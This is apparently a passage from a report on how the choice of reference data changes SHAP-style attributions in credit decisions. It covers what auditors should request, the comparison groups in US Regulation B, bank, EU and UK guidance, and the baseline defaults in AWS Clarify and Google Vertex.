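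> We compared the applicant with the average accepted applicant, because the applicant asked why others got the loan. We repeated the explanation with the most similar accepted applicant and the average of all applicants. Feature *b* raised the score in every comparison, while *c* raised it only in the comparisons with accepted applicants. The lowest rank correlation between the attributions from any two references was −0.4.

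Page limits are a better explanation for moving comparisons to an appendix, especially when they involve maps.

For some methods, comparing references takes a lot of computing time. Stiller and colleagues had to train a new explainer for each reference, which took six to eight hours for a two-dimensional problem, and then spend another one to two hours on the high-accuracy scores. They made the comparison on only two of their problems. Computing time is a weak reason to skip the comparison for tree models. Boulanger's SHAP calculation takes about 2.5 milliseconds per prediction, so a second background would add little.

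Software defaults also let authors publish an explanation without making a deliberate choice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), which proposes a fuller format for explanations, reports using the version of SHAP that runs by default when the user supplies background data. Its paragraph on the calculation does not identify the background rows.

Reviewers can ask for missing information, and Boulanger's withdrawal of the word "representative" reads like a reply to a reviewer. But a reviewer who follows the ten-item checklist will ask which reference was used, not for an alternative reference. Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting a single SHAP run as the explanation, and a reviewer could make the same argument about a single reference.

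Authors have little incentive to look for a reference that weakens their result. Most of the language-model papers that repeated an experiment with another replacement value report that the main finding held. Some researchers may have run the same check, found that their result did not hold as well, and left the check out. A dated list of references would make such omissions easier to detect.

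## What auditors, regulators and software ask for

An auditor can ask for information that a published explanation leaves out. The auditor may be a regulator's examiner, a reviewer inside the organisation or an expert acting for the people affected. They need to find out which reference the organisation used and whether its statements about the scores still hold when the reference changes.

### Files to request and runs to repeat

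Nobody can repeat a calculation from a description such as "a representative sample of applicants", so the auditor should ask for files:

| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| The model, or access to query it, and the exact output explained | The scores divide up this output only |
| The reference rows, with the date and rule of the draw | Two samples that fit the same description can give different scores |
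| The completion rule, with any model that fills in features | Marginal and conditional draws can give different scores from the same rows |
| Seeds, software version and number of coalitions | The auditor needs them to reproduce the run |
| The prediction for the reference | It shows whether the scores add up |
| Rejected references, with dates and reasons | They show what else the organisation could have reported |
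| The letter or report based on the scores | People act on its wording, not on the scores |

The reference rows may be other customers' financial records, so an organisation may share them only in confidence or not at all. If it refuses, it can let the auditor query the model instead. The auditor can then compute attributions against rows from another source using KernelSHAP, which needs only predictions from the model. The organisation has to allow a large number of queries, because one explanation can take 100,000 predictions or more.

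The auditor should begin by repeating the original run with the same files and seeds. If the scores differ, something that affected them is probably missing from the files, although a seed does not always control every random draw.

Adding up the scores can then expose a mislabelled reference. Suppose the lender with the four-feature loan model submits scores of 1, 3, 6 and 1.6 for the rejected applicant, and says it compared this person with the average of all applicants. The scores sum to 11.6 and the prediction is 9.4, so the reference prediction must be −2.2. The model returns 0 for the average applicant, so the lender must have used a different reference. A matching sum would not prove the label right, because many references share the same prediction.

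Rerunning the attributions with new seeds shows how much of the variation is sampling noise. The auditor then runs the rejected references and at least one more that the auditor chooses. The auditor should also pick the cases, for example every contested decision plus a random sample of the others, and compare each result with what the organisation told the person concerned.

Some findings call for more questions. If the organisation changed its background data after a complaint, the auditor should ask who decided to change them and why. If a sensitive feature such as sex scores exactly zero, the auditor should check whether every reference row has the applicant's own value for it, which would make the score zero. Perfect agreement between repeated runs may mean the background is a fixed handful of cluster centres. An organisation with no list of rejected references may have accepted a software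 default, and may not know which one.

### Why the organisation should not choose alone

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between cooperative settings, such as debugging a model, and adversarial ones, in which the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposed interests. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant has little incentive to choose the most revealing explanation, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision.

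Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can, without lying, choose whichever plausible explanation suits it. It can vary the attribution method, the settings, the model itself and the reference data. In a toy example, they show that changing the reference data can shift almost the whole attribution from one feature to another.

An auditor also cannot rely on an explanation just because it looks sensible. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy, then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. They show this in individual cases and do not measure how often it happens, but it is a good reason to rerun explanations as well as read them.

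They go further and advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the organisation's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on a dataset the examiner chooses. This is sound advice for finding discrimination, but a lender that has to give applicants reasons can give misleading ones, so someone also has to check the reasons.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner can check an explanation for more than basic consistency with the model, because no explanation is the correct one. That seems too pessimistic. Even without a correct explanation, an examiner can discover that a letter gives savings as the main reason when savings rank first in only one of three reasonable comparisons.

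Letting the auditor alone choose the reference would create a similar problem, since an auditor can look for the one that makes a model look worst. It would be fairer for both sides to propose references, include the comparison the affected person asked about, and settle the list before anyone computes a score.

### Two comparison groups in US credit rules

Organisations can choose their own reference under US credit rules, US guidance for banks, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act and the UK regulator's notes on SHAP. None of these requires organisations to disclose the reference behind an attribution or to try another one. The US credit rules come closest, because they describe acceptable comparison groups.

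Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, allows a lender that uses a credit score to select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may instead use the average of all applicants, or any method that gives results substantially similar to either.

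These two groups are two references. On a scorecard that adds up points, the shortfall on each factor is that factor's attribution with the sign reversed. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 70 | 30 |
| Debts | 35 | 42 | 7 | 60 | 25 |
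| Savings | 20 | 42 | 22 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of employment | 30 | 45 | 15 | 38 | 8 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 31 | 6 | 32 | 7 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 55 | 230 | 80 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it will name savings and length of employment under the first method, but payment history and debts under the second. People who barely pass this scorecard tend to make up for weak payment records with savings and steady jobs, so the applicant's weak record hardly stands out.

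Listing more reasons helps only partly. The CFPB says that listing more than four is unlikely to help an applicant. Even with four, payment history would come first in one letter and be missing from the other.

The CFPB also forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason, but in this example the choice of comparison determines whether payment history is one. The lender's letter doesn't have to name the comparison group or say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Adding "compared with applicants who just passed" would tell the applicant what the reasons mean.

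Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. A neural network doesn't score factors separately, so a lender might run SHAP with one of the two groups as background data. This looks like a natural extension of the commentary, but the lender would also have to choose between marginal and conditional draws, which the commentary does not cover. It is also unclear what would count as "substantially similar" results for a model whose factors interact.

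Recent amendments appear to leave these rules on reasons unchanged. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. They concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

### What examiners have reported

Examiners check how lenders select reasons. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies whose machine-learning models in some cases used more than a thousand variables. The companies had not validated that their process for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate it, and the companies changed their procedures and reported on their efforts.

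The CFPB wrote that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate their accuracy. An accuracy check alone would not settle which reference to use, because both letters in the scorecard example would pass if the examiner checked each against its own comparison group. The lender would also have to name the group or show that its stated reasons did not depend on it.

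The report discloses little about the audit. It doesn't name the companies, the explanation methods or the comparison groups, and it includes no attributions. A reader can't tell whether the examiners asked about references.

The same report shows that examiners can search for alternative models themselves. At credit card lenders, they found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Using open-source tools, they found alternatives to most of the models they reviewed that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. Rerunning a sample of explanations with different background data should take less work than searching for alternative models.

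### Guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound. It also lists comparing alternative assumptions among the tests a bank may run. It does not discuss attributions or their references.

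A bank could still apply the guidance to its explanations. The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, and SHAP software seems to fit that definition. The background data would then be an assumption for the bank to document, and repeating the calculation with a second background would test that assumption. This is an interpretation that the regulators have not spelled out.

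Vendor software makes such a test harder. The Federal Reserve warns that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's product, and the background rows could easily be missing too. A bank that wants to check a vendor's explanations should ask for the rows, or for the ability to supply its own, before it signs the contract.

The guidance is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announces an upcoming request for information about banks' use of AI, which would be an opportunity to propose a rule on references.

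### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

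An applicant could reasonably argue that a list of scores without a reference is neither clear nor meaningful, because the sign and size of a score depend on the reference. But the article does not mention attributions or references, so an organisation could also comply by giving another kind of explanation.

The date when people can start using this right is uncertain. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The provisions it did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes the original proposal, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

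Article 86 is in a different chapter, so if the final law kept that wording, the right has existed since August 2026. But the rule that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so an organisation might argue that nobody can invoke the right before December 2027.

Article 13, which concerns the design of high-risk systems, is in the postponed part. Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft of the article, which required systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The instructions for use had to cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and the specifications for input data. Bordt and colleagues concluded that the draft required transparency but arguably not explanation in the computer science sense. Their summary includes no duty to describe an explanation's reference.

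The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations that make certain fully automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Official guidance quoted by Bordt and colleagues recommends finding simple ways to tell people the criteria behind a decision, and does not necessarily call for a complex explanation of the algorithm. The quoted provisions do not mention a comparison group, though naming one would fit easily into such an account.

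Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives technical advice on SHAP in its *Annexe 3*, which explains that SHAP leaves out a feature by replacing it with a randomly selected stand-in. The annexe warns that this sampling assumes the features are independent, and that the analyst's definition of the domain is somewhat arbitrary. It does not tell organisations to report where the stand-ins came from or to repeat the calculation with different ones.

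The ICO is more direct about LIME, warning that a small change in the size of the neighbourhood around an input can greatly change the explanation. A similar warning about background data would be useful, particularly since the annexe says SHAP guarantees consistency and accuracy, which a reader could take to mean that the scores don't depend on the analyst's choices. The ICO's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code, and *Explaining decisions made with AI* says the guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in the law.

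### What the software chooses and records

When the law does not specify a reference, a software default can determine it. SageMaker Clarify, an explanation tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), calculates a baseline from the input data if the user does not provide one. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* says it uses k-means or k-prototypes, a related method that also handles categorical data. A user who accepts this default gets cluster centres as the reference, and that choice can change the top features.

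AWS tells users to expect different explanations of the same prediction with different baselines, and calls the choice of baseline crucial. It suggests an average applicant as an uninformative baseline, or applicants from a similar demographic background if the user wants to know why one applicant fared worse than those others. The second baseline is legitimate for that question, but it can't show whether the model treats demographic groups differently, because it holds the group constant.

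Clarify can also explain predictions as the model makes them. The user must supply a baseline configuration for this, according to AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig*, and can set a seed to get the same result every time. An auditor needs the same seed to reproduce a score, and other seeds to see how noisy it is. AWS has closed Clarify to new customers and plans no new features, so it is unlikely to add a built-in comparison of baselines.

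Google's Vertex Explainable AI also picks baselines when the user specifies none. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions "might change significantly as you switch baselines" and advises users to choose one that suits their question. For models that users train themselves, Google Cloud's *Improving explanations* suggests trying median values first, then random values, then the minimum and maximum values together, and finally an additional random baseline.

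Google Cloud offers this sequence as a way to fix explanations that fail two checks, though users could also treat it as a ready-made reference set. The first check compares the prediction with the baseline's prediction, and a difference below 0.05 suggests that the baseline may need changing. The second checks the approximation error, which for Integrated Gradients measures how far the sum of the scores is from the total that completeness requires. Google recommends adjusting the configuration if this error exceeds 0.05.

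A new baseline may well reduce the approximation error, but it also changes what the scores measure. More integration steps reduce the error without changing what they measure, so a user should try them first. A low error is not evidence of low reference sensitivity, since the scores in the four-feature example add up exactly against every reference.

The minimum and maximum baselines also need care because they may describe an applicant who doesn't exist. A row of every column's minimum, for example, might combine the lowest age, income and debts in the data.

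Vertex's results contain no measure of how much the scores depend on the baseline. Deno's *GoogleCloudAiplatformV1Attribution*, a third-party listing of the output fields, lists one field for the set of scores, one for the approximation error and one each for the predictions at the input and the baseline. The remaining fields identify which output the scores explain. A user who wants to compare baselines has to run each one separately, by setting up the model again, redeploying it with new settings or requesting a new batch of predictions.

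The listing also has no field for the baseline itself. An organisation that saves only these results can later show what the model predicted for the baseline, but not which values the baseline contained. It should save the explanation settings with every batch of scores, and an auditor should ask for both. If the organisation let Vertex choose the baseline, the settings may not contain the values either, so it is safest to specify a baseline from the start.
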